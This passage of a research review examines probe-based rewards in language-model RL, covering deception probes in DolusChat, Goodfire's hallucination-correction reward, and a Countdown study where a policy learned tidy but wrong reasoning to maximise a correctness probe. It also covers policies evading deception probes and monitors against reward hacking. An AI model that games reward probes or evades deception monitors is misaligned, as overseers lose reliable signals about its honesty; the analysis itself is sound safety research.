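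Changing which model writes the responses can reduce a detector's accuracy as much as changing the topic. The responses in DolusChat are fairly short and come from other companies' models. Hollinsworth and colleagues had the policy's starting model write the responses instead, but kept the old detector. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the detector flagged more than half of the truthful responses when its threshold was set for a high detection rate. Training a new detector on the model's own responses largely solved the problem. The researchers therefore advise developers to collect varied, representative detector data before moving to larger models.

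DolusChat leaves open whether the detector has to be a probe. Every lie in the dataset contradicts something in the prompt, so a language model that reads the conversation can usually spot it, as GPT-4o did when it served as the judge. Hollinsworth and colleagues expect such text-based monitors to outperform probes there. A probe should have an advantage when the text contains no evidence of the lie, but none of these experiments tested that.

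They also kept the probe out of the reinforcement learning. In *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), Taufeeque and colleagues put deception probes directly into the reward. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that policies could learn to evade the probes in that setting too, but that a strong enough KL penalty or a large enough weight on the probe's penalty prevented this.

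## Probe rewards for correcting factual errors in long answers (February 2026)

Cundy and Gleave did not give the policy their lie detector's score. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for interpreting language models, put probe scores back into the reward in *Features as Rewards* (February 2026), this time for long answers full of names, dates and figures. Its researchers trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter chat model from Google.

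The researchers scored each claim separately because a single score for a long answer would not show which claims are false. One probe finds the claims in an answer, and a second estimates whether each is false. The policy then maintains, retracts or corrects each flagged claim, and two further probes score the retractions and corrections. Only these last two probes contribute to the reward.

Goodfire reports that the trained model, when run with its probes, produces 58% fewer hallucinations (false claims presented as fact) than the original model. Without the probes, the reduction is 10%.

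### Five million labelled claims

The prompts come from LongFact++, which covers subjects such as medicine, law and biography. One prompt asks for the technical specifications of the F-22 fighter's engines. The researchers added an instruction to the roughly 21,000 prompts used to build the system, asking for as many specific details as possible. This discourages vague answers and makes errors common.

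Gemma wrote four answers to each prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, then listed the checkable claims in each answer and looked them up with web search. It checked every claim twice, and the researchers kept a verdict only if both checks agreed. This gave them almost 5 million claims, of which 65% were supported, 23% were not, and 12% remained undecided. The average answer contained 65 claims, 15 of them false.

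The reward probes needed examples of good and bad corrections. The researchers showed Gemma each false claim as if a grader had flagged it in a student's answer, and asked Gemma to maintain, correct or retract it from memory. Gemma maintained 39% of the false claims, corrected 48% and retracted 13%. Gemini then graded the corrections and retractions, again with web search. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, but 69% of the retractions withdrew the right part of the claim.

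### Attention probes

None of the four probes is strictly linear. The one that finds claims is a small four-layer transformer. It takes the activations from layer 20 of Gemma's 48 and predicts whether each token belongs to the same claim as the token before it.

The other three are attention probes. A linear probe usually takes one token's activation or the average over all tokens, whereas an attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. Leaving out a normalisation step, it computes:

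`a_t = softmax( q · K h_t / √d )`

`output = w · Σ a_t V h_t`

Here h_t is the activation at token t, d is the length of q, and q, K, V and w are learned. The softmax turns the tokens' raw scores into positive weights a_t that add up to 1. If a claim has three tokens with raw scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the tokens' contributions before weighting are 3, −1 and −1, the weighted sum is 2.15, and the sigmoid turns it into a probability of 0.90 that the claim is false. A plain average of the contributions would be 0.33, for a probability of 0.58. An attention probe can therefore put most of the weight on a single wrong digit in a date, whereas averaging would dilute that digit's contribution.

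For fixed weights a_t, the output is a weighted sum of activations, as in a linear probe, but the full probe is non-linear because the weights depend on the activations. Each of Goodfire's attention probes runs 8 to 32 of these calculations in parallel and has several million parameters, compared with a few thousand in a linear probe. The researchers fitted the correction probe on about 489,000 graded examples. A classifier of that size could learn new rules from that much data, such as that a citation with exact page numbers is usually invented. Such a rule can make the reward more accurate, but it isn't knowledge that Gemma already had.

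The probe that classifies claims had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out answers from the original model. The system flags a claim when the probe's output reaches 0.7. In the trained policy's test answers, 85% to 88% of the flagged claims were false, depending on whether the policy's corrections stayed in the text.

### Scoring a correction

In outline, the reward for a correction or retraction is a product:

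`reward = legibility × substantiveness × probe score`

A frozen copy of the original Gemma scores legibility and substantiveness as 0 or 1 each, by reading the text and answering in words. A correction counts as substantive if it names the error and gives a specific replacement, even if the replacement is false. To count, a retraction must identify what it withdraws. The correction or retraction probe takes the frozen copy's activations and outputs a probability of success, which is the probe score.

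Like the −1 that Macijauskas gave to any response other than "Yes" or "No", the first two factors restrict the policy to the kind of text that the probe was fitted to score, but they let it write a sentence or two.

The full rules also give illegible or overlong text a reward of −0.2 and give no reward to text that mentions "the student" or "the grader". The program limits the correction probe's score to between 0.1 and 0.95, and caps the reward at 0.65 for a correction that fails a stricter test of substance. It multiplies retraction rewards by 0.65 so that a successful correction is worth more than a retraction.

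Even with this discount, a policy could earn steady rewards by retracting everything. The researchers therefore aimed for 60 corrections to every 40 retractions. They subtract a charge λ from the retraction probe's score and adjust it at every step:

`λ_new = λ_old + 0.2 · (share of retractions − 0.4)`

If 70% of the policy's responses are retractions, λ rises by 0.06, so retracting becomes slightly less rewarding. This adjustment was necessary because the policy at first retracted far more claims than it fixed. After 60 training steps, it successfully retracted about half of the false claims the probes had caught and fixed fewer than 3%. By step 96, successful retractions had fallen to 21% and fixes had risen to 10%. Their combined rate did not return to its earlier level until about step 240.

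### One false citation

In one test answer, the trained policy cited a 1984 book called *Machine Learning* by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who published no such book. His famous work from that year is the paper "A Theory of the Learnable". The example below follows this citation through a training step, using invented scores.

The first probe marks the citation as one claim. The second gives it a probability of 0.91 of being false, which is above 0.7, so the system flags it. The policy then writes 32 responses to the flagged claim. Five of them might earn these rewards if λ is 0.1:

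| Response | Probe score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says there is no such book and names the 1984 paper | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Says there is no such book and mentions "various papers" | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Says it cannot confirm the book and withdraws the citation | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Says that some details may be wrong | – | 0 | −0.35 |
| Breaks off into gibberish | – | −0.20 | −0.55 |

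The second response fails the stricter test of substance, so its reward stops at 0.65. The third response earns (0.90 − 0.10) × 0.65 = 0.52. Subtracting the average of the five rewards, 0.354, from each reward gives the advantages. The researchers then scale the advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which avoids amplifying tiny differences within a group, as GRPO does.

The reward depends only on the response that follows the false citation, not on whether the policy includes the citation in its answer. The probe that classifies claims is the closest thing to a truth probe in this system, but it only selects which claims the policy is trained on.

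Training ran for 360 steps, each with 32 responses to each of 1,024 claims, or 32,768 responses per step. The probes and judges processed about 11.8 million responses in total, a far more demanding test of a probe reward than Macijauskas's short runs. The researchers used a KL penalty but replaced its reference model with the current policy every 192 steps, so the penalty slowed the policy's drift without tying it permanently to the original model.

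### Where the 58% comes from

The researchers tested the system on 999 new prompts, and Gemini again identified the false claims. The number of false claims per answer fell, as shown below in averages over three random seeds.

| | False claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy without corrections in its text | 15.8 | 10 points |
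| Trained policy with corrections in its text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting what the corrections fixed or broke | 7.4 | 13 points |

The first 10 points come from a change in the policy itself. The reward never applied to the original answers, so this improvement is a side effect of learning to correct them. Training the policy to admit ignorance may have made it slightly more careful in general. Most of the gain came by step 300.

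The largest contribution, 35 points, comes from inserting each correction or retraction into the answer before the policy continues writing. Goodfire suggests that correcting an early error prevents later claims from building on it, and that seeing a correction may also make the model treat accuracy as more important. The policy also made fewer claims when corrections were inserted, 59 per answer instead of 64, but this 7% drop is too small to explain the 39% drop in false claims.

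Even poor corrections have this effect. When the untrained model used the same probes and inserted its own corrections, it resolved only about a fifth of the errors that the probes caught, yet Goodfire attributes a 24.9% reduction to having those corrections in the text. Perhaps any reminder to check facts would help. The researchers could have tested this by inserting "let me check that" at random points, but they report no such control.

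The last 13 points come from corrections and retractions. The probes caught 5.4 of the 9.6 false claims per answer, or 56%. The policy fixed 22% of the caught errors and properly retracted another 36%, for a total of 58%. The overall reduction is also 58%, but it is a different quantity. The system therefore fixed or retracted about a third of the errors that still occurred, or 3.1 per answer.

The researchers subtract 0.9 from those 3.1 to account for damage to true claims. The probes mistakenly flag about one true claim per answer, and the trained policy then corrects or retracts it. Before training, Gemma maintained 29% to 44% of the true claims that the probes wrongly flagged. After training, it maintained almost none, because only corrections and retractions could earn a probe score. In normal use, almost every false alarm therefore turns a true statement into an error or leads to a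 needless retraction.

### What training added

The comparison with the untrained model matters most for judging the reward, because the probes also help without any reinforcement learning.

| System | Reduction in false claims |
|---|---|
| Original model, with probes and corrections in the text | 31% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, with probes and corrections in the text | 39% |
| Trained policy, with corrections kept out of the text | 31% |
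| Trained policy, with corrections in the text | 57% |
| Trained policy, with corrections in the text, best of 32 | 58% |

Just adding the probes to the original model achieves more than half of the headline result. Reinforcement learning adds about 26 points, which is still a large improvement. Keeping the corrections out of the text removes almost as much.

The second row is a kind of comparison that Macijauskas's thesis lacked. The researchers trained Gemma to imitate interventions from the data used to fit the reward probes. The length of the run suggests that they used only the roughly 176,500 successful ones. The resulting model retracted claims about three times as often as it fixed them, and it made no fewer false claims by itself. The data was thus more useful for building a reward than as examples to imitate. But the researchers evaluated only one such run and tried just two learning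 rates, one of which made the model unstable, so a more thorough attempt might narrow the gap.

### Choosing among candidates with the reward probes

The reward probes also work for best-of-N sampling, with N responses to each flagged claim. The system first takes a majority vote among the responses on whether to maintain, correct or retract the claim, then keeps the highest-scoring response of the winning type. If 19 of 32 responses are corrections and 13 are retractions, the system keeps the highest-scoring correction, even if a retraction scored higher.

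The researchers used this method to compare the probes with Gemma's own judgement. They had the untrained model write 256 responses to each flagged claim, then chose among them using either the probes or Gemma's written ratings from 1 to 10.

| Method of choosing | Errors fixed | Errors fixed or retracted |
|---|---|---|
| One response, no choice | 4% | 17% |
| Gemma's ratings, best of 256 | 6% | 22% |
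| Reward probes, best of 256 | 14% | 34% |

The probes were clearly better, especially at finding real fixes. The researchers put the gap at nearly 15 points, although their full results give about 13. In an earlier version of the project, they also trained a policy on Gemma's ratings, and it made more false claims. They considered the experiment too expensive to repeat with the final system.

They conclude that Gemma's activations contain a good ranking of the responses, which the model can't produce when prompted. Goodfire suggests several reasons a model might not use such information. It may be uncertain whether the task calls for facts, since it has also learned to write fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers whether or not they were true. Or the model may check facts in a part of the network that has little influence on its output.

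These explanations are plausible, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the probes' advantage comes from using activations. The probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of graded examples, while Gemma rated the responses with only a prompt. Fine-tuning Gemma on the same grades would make the comparison fairer. If it then did as well as the probes, most of their advantage would be due to training on the grades.

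Selecting the best of many responses was also a weak substitute for training. The trained policy fixed or retracted 52% of the caught errors with a single response, more than the untrained model did with the best of 256. Choosing the best of 32 responses from the trained policy raised this only to 55%.

The 55% figure came from running the probes on the trained policy's own activations. Running them on the frozen model's activations gave practically the same result. The reward probes therefore still worked on the model that had trained against them, so a user doesn't have to run a second copy of Gemma. This is relevant to the objection that using a probe as a reward ruins it as a monitor, although the probes were protected during training because they ran on the frozen copy. Scoring short responses to single claims, rather than whole answers, probably also left the policy fewer ways to exploit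 the reward.

### Cost

Part of the case for a probe reward is its lower cost. Gemini with web search could have graded every response during training, but web search cost $35 per thousand requests. At one request per response, the first 300 steps would have cost $344,064. The researchers estimate that the reward calculations for those steps cost $3,818, for 12.4 hours on 128 GPUs. Goodfire describes the probe method as about 90 times cheaper per response.

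(Its announcement also puts the cost of all 360 steps at roughly $2,500. That is less than the researchers' figure for the rewards of the first 300 steps alone, so at least one of the two must be wrong or count something different.)

The $3,818 excludes the cost of the labels. Checking almost 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, takes about a million requests, which would cost $35,000 at the same price per request. Grading about 660,000 corrections and retractions would add $23,000. With these costs included, the first training run is only about six times cheaper than using Gemini throughout. The advantage grows if developers reuse the probes, because they pay for the fact-checking only once.

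The estimate for Gemini could also be too low or too high. It counts only search fees, so each request would have cost more than estimated. But with a more accurate grader, the policy might have learned the same behaviour from fewer responses.

### Side effects

A policy can reduce its false claims by making fewer claims. To check for this, the researchers counted the claims in answers without inserted corrections and found 63.6 per answer before training and 63.4 after. In a blind comparison of 999 pairs of answers, Gemini rated the trained policy's answer better 50.9% of the time, so training doesn't seem to have made the writing worse.

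The policy also did about as well as the original model on most of ten standard benchmarks. The exception was MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where its score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. The researchers describe all the results as similar, but a two-point drop on MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions is unlikely to be chance. The drop deserves a closer look because the project aims for factual accuracy.

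The mathematics results are less informative than they seem. The original Gemma scored 23.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, with the testing software used here, although its published score is 83.8%. If the software marked most of the correct answers wrong, it could also have missed a loss of ability.

A more visible side effect was that, in about 3% of answers, a bad inserted correction disrupted the rest of the answer. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the policy first corrected a detail about a raid. It later wrote that it knew of no case by that name, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. Better training on text that already contains corrections might prevent this. The researchers expect it to, but they have not tried it.

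### How far to trust the result

Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels for the probes and also judged the final answers, with the same prompts and search tools. If it makes a systematic mistake, the probes will learn it, training will push the policy towards it, and the evaluation will score it as an improvement. For example, Gemini might label an obscure but true claim as false because a web search finds nothing about it. A policy that learned to retract obscure claims would then appear more accurate than it is. The researchers checked more than 500 random examples by hand, which is reassuring, but they don't report how often their labels differed from Gemini's. Grades from people, or at least from a different model, on a sample of the final answers would have been stronger evidence.

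The measure is also lenient in some ways. A retraction lowers the error count as much as a correction does, but it doesn't give the reader the correct fact. The policy retracts more errors than it fixes, and some fixes are hardly more informative than retractions. In an answer about cardiac arrest, for example, the policy had invented a traffic accident at a particular motorway exit to illustrate severe blood loss. It replaced the accident with a general statement about bleeding and dehydration, and Gemini counted the error as fixed.

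All the evidence comes from one model and one collection of prompts. The test prompts cover biography, medicine, law and citations, which also appear in the training data. More than a quarter of the claims in the model's answers to these prompts are false. The system might remove a smaller share of errors from ordinary conversations, where false claims are rarer and the same rate of false alarms would do proportionally more harm.

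Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result, because it presents the work as the first demonstration of its programme for guiding training with interpretability. But it has made the result easier to inspect than most. It published results for every seed and many stages of training, including the figures that show the policy no longer defending true claims, and it runs a public viewer with selected answers from before and after training.

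### Follow-up work

No independent group appears to have replicated the experiment by October 2026. The closest successor is *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), which shares five researchers with the original work. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many separate features, to find unwanted traits that preference data would teach a model, such as flattery or excessive formatting. One of its remedies is to subtract a feature's or probe's score from the reward, as Papadatos and Freedman had done with sycophancy.

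To test the idea, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as overconfidence in a small part of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B. Correcting the reward made these traits much less common than in a model trained on the same data without the correction. Three other remedies worked to varying degrees. One was to explicitly prompt the model to show the trait during training, so that it wouldn't learn to show it unprompted. These experiments support using internal scores to remove an unwanted trait from a reward, but they don't test whether such scores can make answers more factual.

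The forum post *Mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for RL* describes training Qwen3.5-4B with a reward for correct final answers plus token-by-token scores from a sparse autoencoder's features. It reports that the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 64% to 83%, compared with 76% when the same features contributed one score per response. A program could check every final answer, so the feature scores supplemented a reliable reward instead of replacing one.

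## When the probe's score rises and accuracy falls (June 2026)

Goodfire had to use another language model to judge whether its policy had become more accurate. Four months later, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) tested a probe reward on arithmetic puzzles, where a short program can check every answer exactly. The probe's score rose to almost 1 while the policy's accuracy fell sharply.

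The work is a student project for a Stanford course and has not been peer-reviewed. The only model the students trained on the probe's score has 0.5 billion parameters, and they trained it once from each of two starting points. Their experiment shows that a very accurate probe can fail as a reward, but not how often this happens or whether it happens in larger models.

### The puzzles and the probe

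In the task, called Countdown, each puzzle gives three or four small whole numbers and a target. The model has to write an equation that uses every number exactly once and reaches the target. For the numbers 97, 11 and 46 and the target 62, a correct answer is 97 − 46 + 11. The model reasons in writing, then gives its equation. The verifier returns 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one, and 0 if it finds no readable equation.

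Yeung and Ramaswamy's *starting model* was a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B that another researcher had fine-tuned on Countdown. They trained it for 100 steps with RLOO on the verifier's score to produce the *verifier-trained model*. This training raised the share of correct first answers on 406 new puzzles from 29% to 55%.

They then fitted a logistic regression to this model's activations at layer 16, at the marker that ends the written reasoning. The labels recorded whether the next equation was correct, so the probe measures task correctness, not truth in general. Its AUROC on held-out puzzles was 0.98, compared with 0.90 for a probe fitted the same way to the starting model. Probes fitted at random positions in the reasoning reached only 0.56. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the AUROC at the end of the reasoning was 0.97.

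By the usual tests, the probe looked like an excellent reward. Its AUROC averaged 0.93 even within single puzzles, so it could rank competing responses to the same puzzle as well as tell easy puzzles from hard ones.

The probe had one weakness that AUROC doesn't measure. It reads the activation at the end of the reasoning, before the model has written the equation, so it can only predict whether a correct answer will follow. Two responses with the same reasoning but different equations receive the same score. This does no harm as long as the model copies a solution it has found in its reasoning, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does.

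### Two training runs

In both runs, the probe's estimated probability of a correct answer was the only reward. The program recorded the verifier's score but did not use it for training. Run A began with the verifier-trained model, whose responses had been used to train the probe. Run B began with the starting model. Each run lasted 100 steps and used the same settings as the earlier training with the verifier.

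| Step | Run A, probe | Run A, verifier | Run B, probe | Run B, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In run A, the two scores stayed close for about 30 steps. Then the probe's score climbed quickly and the verifier's score fell. In run B, the scores separated almost at once, and most of the drop in the verifier's score came in the first 20 steps. The scores may have separated later in run A because its policy at first wrote the kind of response the students had used to fit the probe. But the two policies also differed in skill, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

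Yeung and Ramaswamy give two figures for the drop in accuracy in run A, 25 points and 31 points, which come from different measures. The verifier's score in the training log fell 25 points, from 0.572 to 0.321. The share of correct first answers on the held-out puzzles fell 31 points, from 55.0% to 23.6%. For run B they quote the held-out measure, which fell 22 points, from 29.0% to 7.3%.

Accuracy at the end of the runs was probably lower than the training log shows. The students label the column as accuracy, but it may be the average verifier score, in which a readable wrong equation counts as 0.1. If 7.3% of run B's equations were correct and all the others were readable but wrong, the average score would be 0.073 + 0.927 × 0.1 = 0.166, which is the last value in the log. In that case, about one answer in 14 was correct by the end, rather than the one in six that the column label implies.

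The policy lost more than half of its initial accuracy as the probe's score rose, which is a clear case of overoptimisation. When Macijauskas trained GPT-2 XL on a probe's score, the reward also rose, but accuracy hardly changed.

### The style of a correct answer

On the puzzle with 97, 11 and 46, run B's policy opened with "Let me analyze this step by step" and arrived at (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and equals 137. Asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, it answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which uses each number once but equals 84.

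Yeung and Ramaswamy measured this style by checking each response for seven features, including "let me", "step by step", "therefore", numbered steps and phrases that claim success, such as "this works".

| | Verifier-trained model | Run B after training |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of features | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Responses with at least three | 15% | 100% |
| Correlation between features and correctness | 0.32 | 0.03 |

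An orderly explanation was a moderately good sign of a correct answer in the verifier-trained model's responses. The probe could therefore improve its predictions by detecting orderliness in addition to successful calculation. Its training data contained no examples chosen to separate the two, such as sloppy correct solutions paired with tidy wrong ones. A policy trained on the probe's score could then earn a high reward by writing a tidy explanation without doing the arithmetic.

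This explanation fits the responses well, but the counts don't prove it. The two correlations come from different models, because run B began with the starting model, not the verifier-trained one. They show that the style spread to every response and stopped predicting correctness, but not how much it raised the probe's score. The students could have measured that by removing the stock phrases from run B's responses and scoring the responses again. As a related remedy, they propose fitting the probe on correct and incorrect solutions rewritten in the same neutral prose, but they have not tried it.

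The score may also have risen without any change in the text. The probe read the activations of a reference model, which the program reloaded from the latest checkpoint each round, so an identical response could score higher later in training. The students don't report scoring the final responses with the original model's activations, which would show how much of the rise came from the text.

They also say that the model in run A learned a different trick, writing many answers in one response, but this is doubtful. According to their appendix, the program that generated training responses stopped each one at its first answer, and the probe reads an activation that comes before any answer. If run A used that program, extra answers could not have increased the reward, so they were at most a side effect.

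### Steering along the probe's direction

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested whether training had changed how the model uses the probe's direction. They steered the model by pausing it at the end of its reasoning, adding a vector along the probe's weights w to the activation, and letting it write its answer. If the model uses this direction to produce correct answers, steering along it should raise accuracy. As a control, they added a random vector of the same length.

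They repeated the test on run A's final model with a second direction, taken from a probe fitted at points where the model expresses confidence. This direction also predicts correctness, but it is almost perpendicular to the first and was not part of the reward. The table shows accuracy at the middle of three steering strengths.

| Model and direction | No steering | Steered | Random vector | Steered minus random |
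|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier-trained model, reward direction | 57.7% | 59.8% | 57.7% | +2.1 points |
| Run A, reward direction | 23.7% | 25.3% | 17.0% | +8.3 points |
| Run A, second direction | 27.8% | 24.2% | 25.8% | −1.5 points |

The students conclude that the probe's direction could only be read before training, and that training on the probe's score made it partly control the answer. They add that this change was specific to the rewarded direction.

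The evidence for this claim is thin, though the reward's failure is well documented by other evidence. Each test used about 100 puzzles, and the report gives no margins of error. Steering along the reward direction raised run A's accuracy by only 1.6 points over no steering. Most of its 8.3-point lead over the random vector arose because the random vector lowered accuracy to 17.0%. In the test of the second direction, on the same model at the same strength, accuracy with a random vector was 25.8%, so the two random controls differ by more than the effect. At the highest strength, steering along the reward direction did 5 points worse than the random vector.

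### The same probe as a selector

The probe worked much better for choosing among responses than as a training reward. The verifier-trained model solved 54.9% of the puzzles with one response. Sampling 16 responses and keeping the one with the highest probe score raised this to 67.0%, a gain of 12.1 points. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gain was 8.6 points.

Sampling one response at a time and stopping once the score reached 0.95 worked equally well (67.5%) and needed only 6.3 responses on average. The score could also determine when the model should not answer. Of the responses that scored at least 0.86, about half of the total, 98% were correct.

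All 16 candidates come from the same model that produced the probe's training data, so the probe is still scoring familiar text. Selection is also a milder test than training, as with the sycophancy penalty. Tidy but wrong responses that are rare can occasionally be selected from 16 candidates, but 100 training updates can make them the model's normal output.

### Keeping the verifier in the reward

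Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried two ways of using the probe in training alongside the verifier, and described a third that they did not test. They explain the differences by how much "gradient access" the policy has to the probe. The phrase is misleading, because no gradient passes from the probe to the policy in any of these designs, including the two runs that failed. The designs differ in how the probe's score enters the advantage.

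The example below uses invented scores for four responses to one puzzle. The last three columns give the RLOO advantage when the reward is the probe's score alone, the probe's score times the verifier's, and the verifier's score with the probe supplying the baseline.

| Response | Verifier | Probe | Probe alone | Product | Probe as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and tidy | 1 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
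| Correct and terse | 1 | 0.60 | −0.11 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Wrong and tidy | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.41 | −0.42 | −0.48 |
| Wrong and terse | 0.1 | 0.20 | −0.65 | −0.53 | −0.75 |

When the probe's score is the only reward, training raises the probability of the tidy wrong answer the most and lowers that of the terse correct one. When the reward is the product, no wrong answer can receive more than 0.1. The policy can still increase its reward by making a correct answer tidier, but a tidy wrong answer no longer gives it an advantage.

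After 100 steps with the product as the reward, 61.1% of first answers were correct, compared with 58.3% after training on the verifier alone. (These tests seem to use all 500 puzzles that the students generated, including 94 that overlapped with the training puzzles, which may be why 58.3% is higher than the 55% reported earlier.) The difference was not statistically significant when only one response per puzzle was counted, so multiplying by the probe's score didn't clearly help, though it did no visible damage.

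The second design used the probe to choose which responses to train on. The program sampled eight responses per puzzle, kept the four with the highest probe scores, and set the advantages of the other four to zero. The verifier still scored the four kept responses. First-answer accuracy was 59.8%, again not significantly better than 58.3%.

The average number of answers per response fell from 1.83 to 0.91, which means at least 9% of the new policy's responses contained no answer. The students describe the new policy as committing early and getting it right, but that can't be true of responses with no answer. The cause of the drop is unclear.

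Both designs need the verifier during training. One multiplies the probe's score by the verifier's output, and the other uses the verifier to score the selected responses. Yeung and Ramaswamy argue that such designs matter even more where no verifier exists, but neither design can be used there. For those tasks, where a truth probe would be most useful, their results support using the probe to select responses after training, but don't show a safe way to train with it.

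### The probe as a baseline

The third design leaves the reward entirely to the verifier. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest that RLOO subtract the average probe score of the other responses instead of their average reward. They wrote the code but did not run the comparison, so their case rests on a standard piece of mathematics. If a baseline b doesn't depend on the response y, its average contribution to the update is zero:

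`E[ b · ∇ log π(y|x) ] = b · ∇ Σ π(y|x) = b · ∇ 1 = 0`

The sum runs over all possible responses, whose probabilities always add up to 1. A bad baseline can make individual updates noisier, but it can't change their average. Training therefore doesn't push the policy to fool a probe used as a baseline.

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) tested a closely related method on tasks with verifiers, such as mathematics, code and logic puzzles. A linear probe predicts the average reward the policy will earn on a prompt. Its inputs are the policy's activations on the prompt and on a response, and measures of how uncertain the policy was about its words. The researchers refit the probe repeatedly during training. For each prompt, they sample two responses and use the activations from one to compute the baseline for the other.

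The method scored slightly higher than DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, and RLOO with both Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model. With Qwen3-4B, it averaged 58.1 across 17 benchmarks, compared with 56.8 for DAPO and 56.4 for RLOO. With OLMo-3, it averaged 49.9, compared with 48.0 for DAPO and 48.3 for RLOO.

In another of their experiments, the probe computed each response's baseline from that same response, and the average on mathematics benchmarks fell from 50.1 to 40.7. The advantage is then R − b(y), where b(y) depends on what the policy wrote, so the proof above no longer applies. The policy can raise its advantage by writing reasoning that makes the probe predict failure. This variant also sampled only one response per prompt, but that explains little of the drop, since another single-response version, in which the probe used only the prompt, scored 47.5.

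### Filters in larger models

*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) uses a probe to filter responses when fine-tuning models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The probe detects padding, defined as reasoning that continues after the model could have given the correct answer. The policy writes a response, and a fixed copy of the original model processes it to produce the activations that the probe scores. If the average probe score is too high, the response loses its verifier reward and has no direct effect on the update.

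On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the share of responses that the probe marked as padded fell from 27% to 8%. This figure could be misleading because the probe was also used in training, but GPT-4.1 found a similar change when it judged the responses without seeing the probe's scores. By GPT-4.1's strict standard, the share of responses free of padding rose from 49% to 73%.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 83.0% on school mathematics but fell from 21.4% to 18.3% in the final test on LiveCodeBench, a difference of four problems out of 131. Parekh and Goyal's main table instead gives the best LiveCodeBench score during training, which rose. Because the experiment targeted padding rather than truth, it supports only the general idea of filtering by a probe.

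Filtering out the responses a probe flags limits the harm from the probe's mistakes but doesn't eliminate it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on tasks with loopholes and used probes to detect responses that exploited the loopholes. When they penalized flagged responses, the policies first learned to cheat in ways that the probe missed, and later their activations changed too. Dropping the flagged responses from training prevented the change in activations but not all of the cheating. On a task that rewarded invented details in biographies, even their improved probe helped only a little.

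Wong and colleagues also found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. Monitors with simulated random errors did better than real monitors of similar accuracy, because random errors contain no pattern for a policy to learn. This supports the explanation of the Countdown failure. A probe that is wrong at random 5% of the time is still a good reward, but if it is wrong whenever a bad answer has a tidy explanation, the policy can learn to give bad answers tidy explanations.

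### Why Goodfire's reward held up

Goodfire trained its policy for longer on its probes' scores, and the policy became more accurate. This doesn't contradict the result of the Countdown runs, because the two experiments differ in many ways.

| | Countdown runs | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|
| Size of policy | 0.5 billion parameters | 12 billion parameters |
| Model that supplies the activations | Latest checkpoint, reloaded each round | Fixed copy of the original model |
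| Text that the probe scores | Reasoning, up to the answer | Whole correction or retraction |
| Other checks in the reward | None | Legibility, substance, length |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Training steps | 100 | 360 |

The fixed copy is the most obvious candidate, because with it the policy can't raise its score without changing the text. Goodfire credits the fixed copy and its checks on the text with keeping the policy from evading the probes. But a fixed copy is not enough by itself. Macijauskas also used one, and GPT-2 XL still got higher rewards for meaningless fragments. And since Wong and colleagues' policies exploited errors in the text before their activations shifted, the Countdown policy might have learned the tidy style even with a fixed copy.

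Goodfire's probe also had better training data for this purpose. Of the roughly 489,000 attempted corrections used to fit the correction probe, 73% failed to address the actual error. A probe that recognised only the form of a correction would have been wrong on most of these examples. In the Countdown probe's data, by contrast, the form of a good solution did predict success. This difference fits the observed failure better than any other. However, Goodfire's probes are also much larger and read every token of the text they score, including the new fact in a correction, so the training data may not be the only cause.

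The additional checks limited what Goodfire's policy could write, and capping the probe's score at 0.95 removed any benefit from pushing the score towards 1, which the Countdown policies had done. These measures block gibberish and vague answers, but they can't explain why the corrections became more accurate, because a specific, well-written false correction passes all of them.

The KL penalty in the Countdown runs was almost certainly too weak to matter. If it was computed from the logged KL divergence, which reached 0.54 in run B, the penalty was 0.54 times the weight of 0.001, or about 0.0005, compared with a reward of 0.99. Goodfire's weight was 20 times larger. Cundy and Gleave found that the KL weight could determine whether a policy became honest or learned to evade a mediocre detector, so a stronger penalty might have helped here too.

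The Countdown reward can't have failed because of longer training, since Goodfire used more steps and far more responses. But the number of steps is a poor measure of how far a policy moves. With the optimisers commonly used for language models, each step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. A weight could therefore move by at most about 0.001 in the Countdown runs and 0.00036 in Goodfire's, so the shorter training may have moved the policy further. Goodfire says that more optimisation might change its result.

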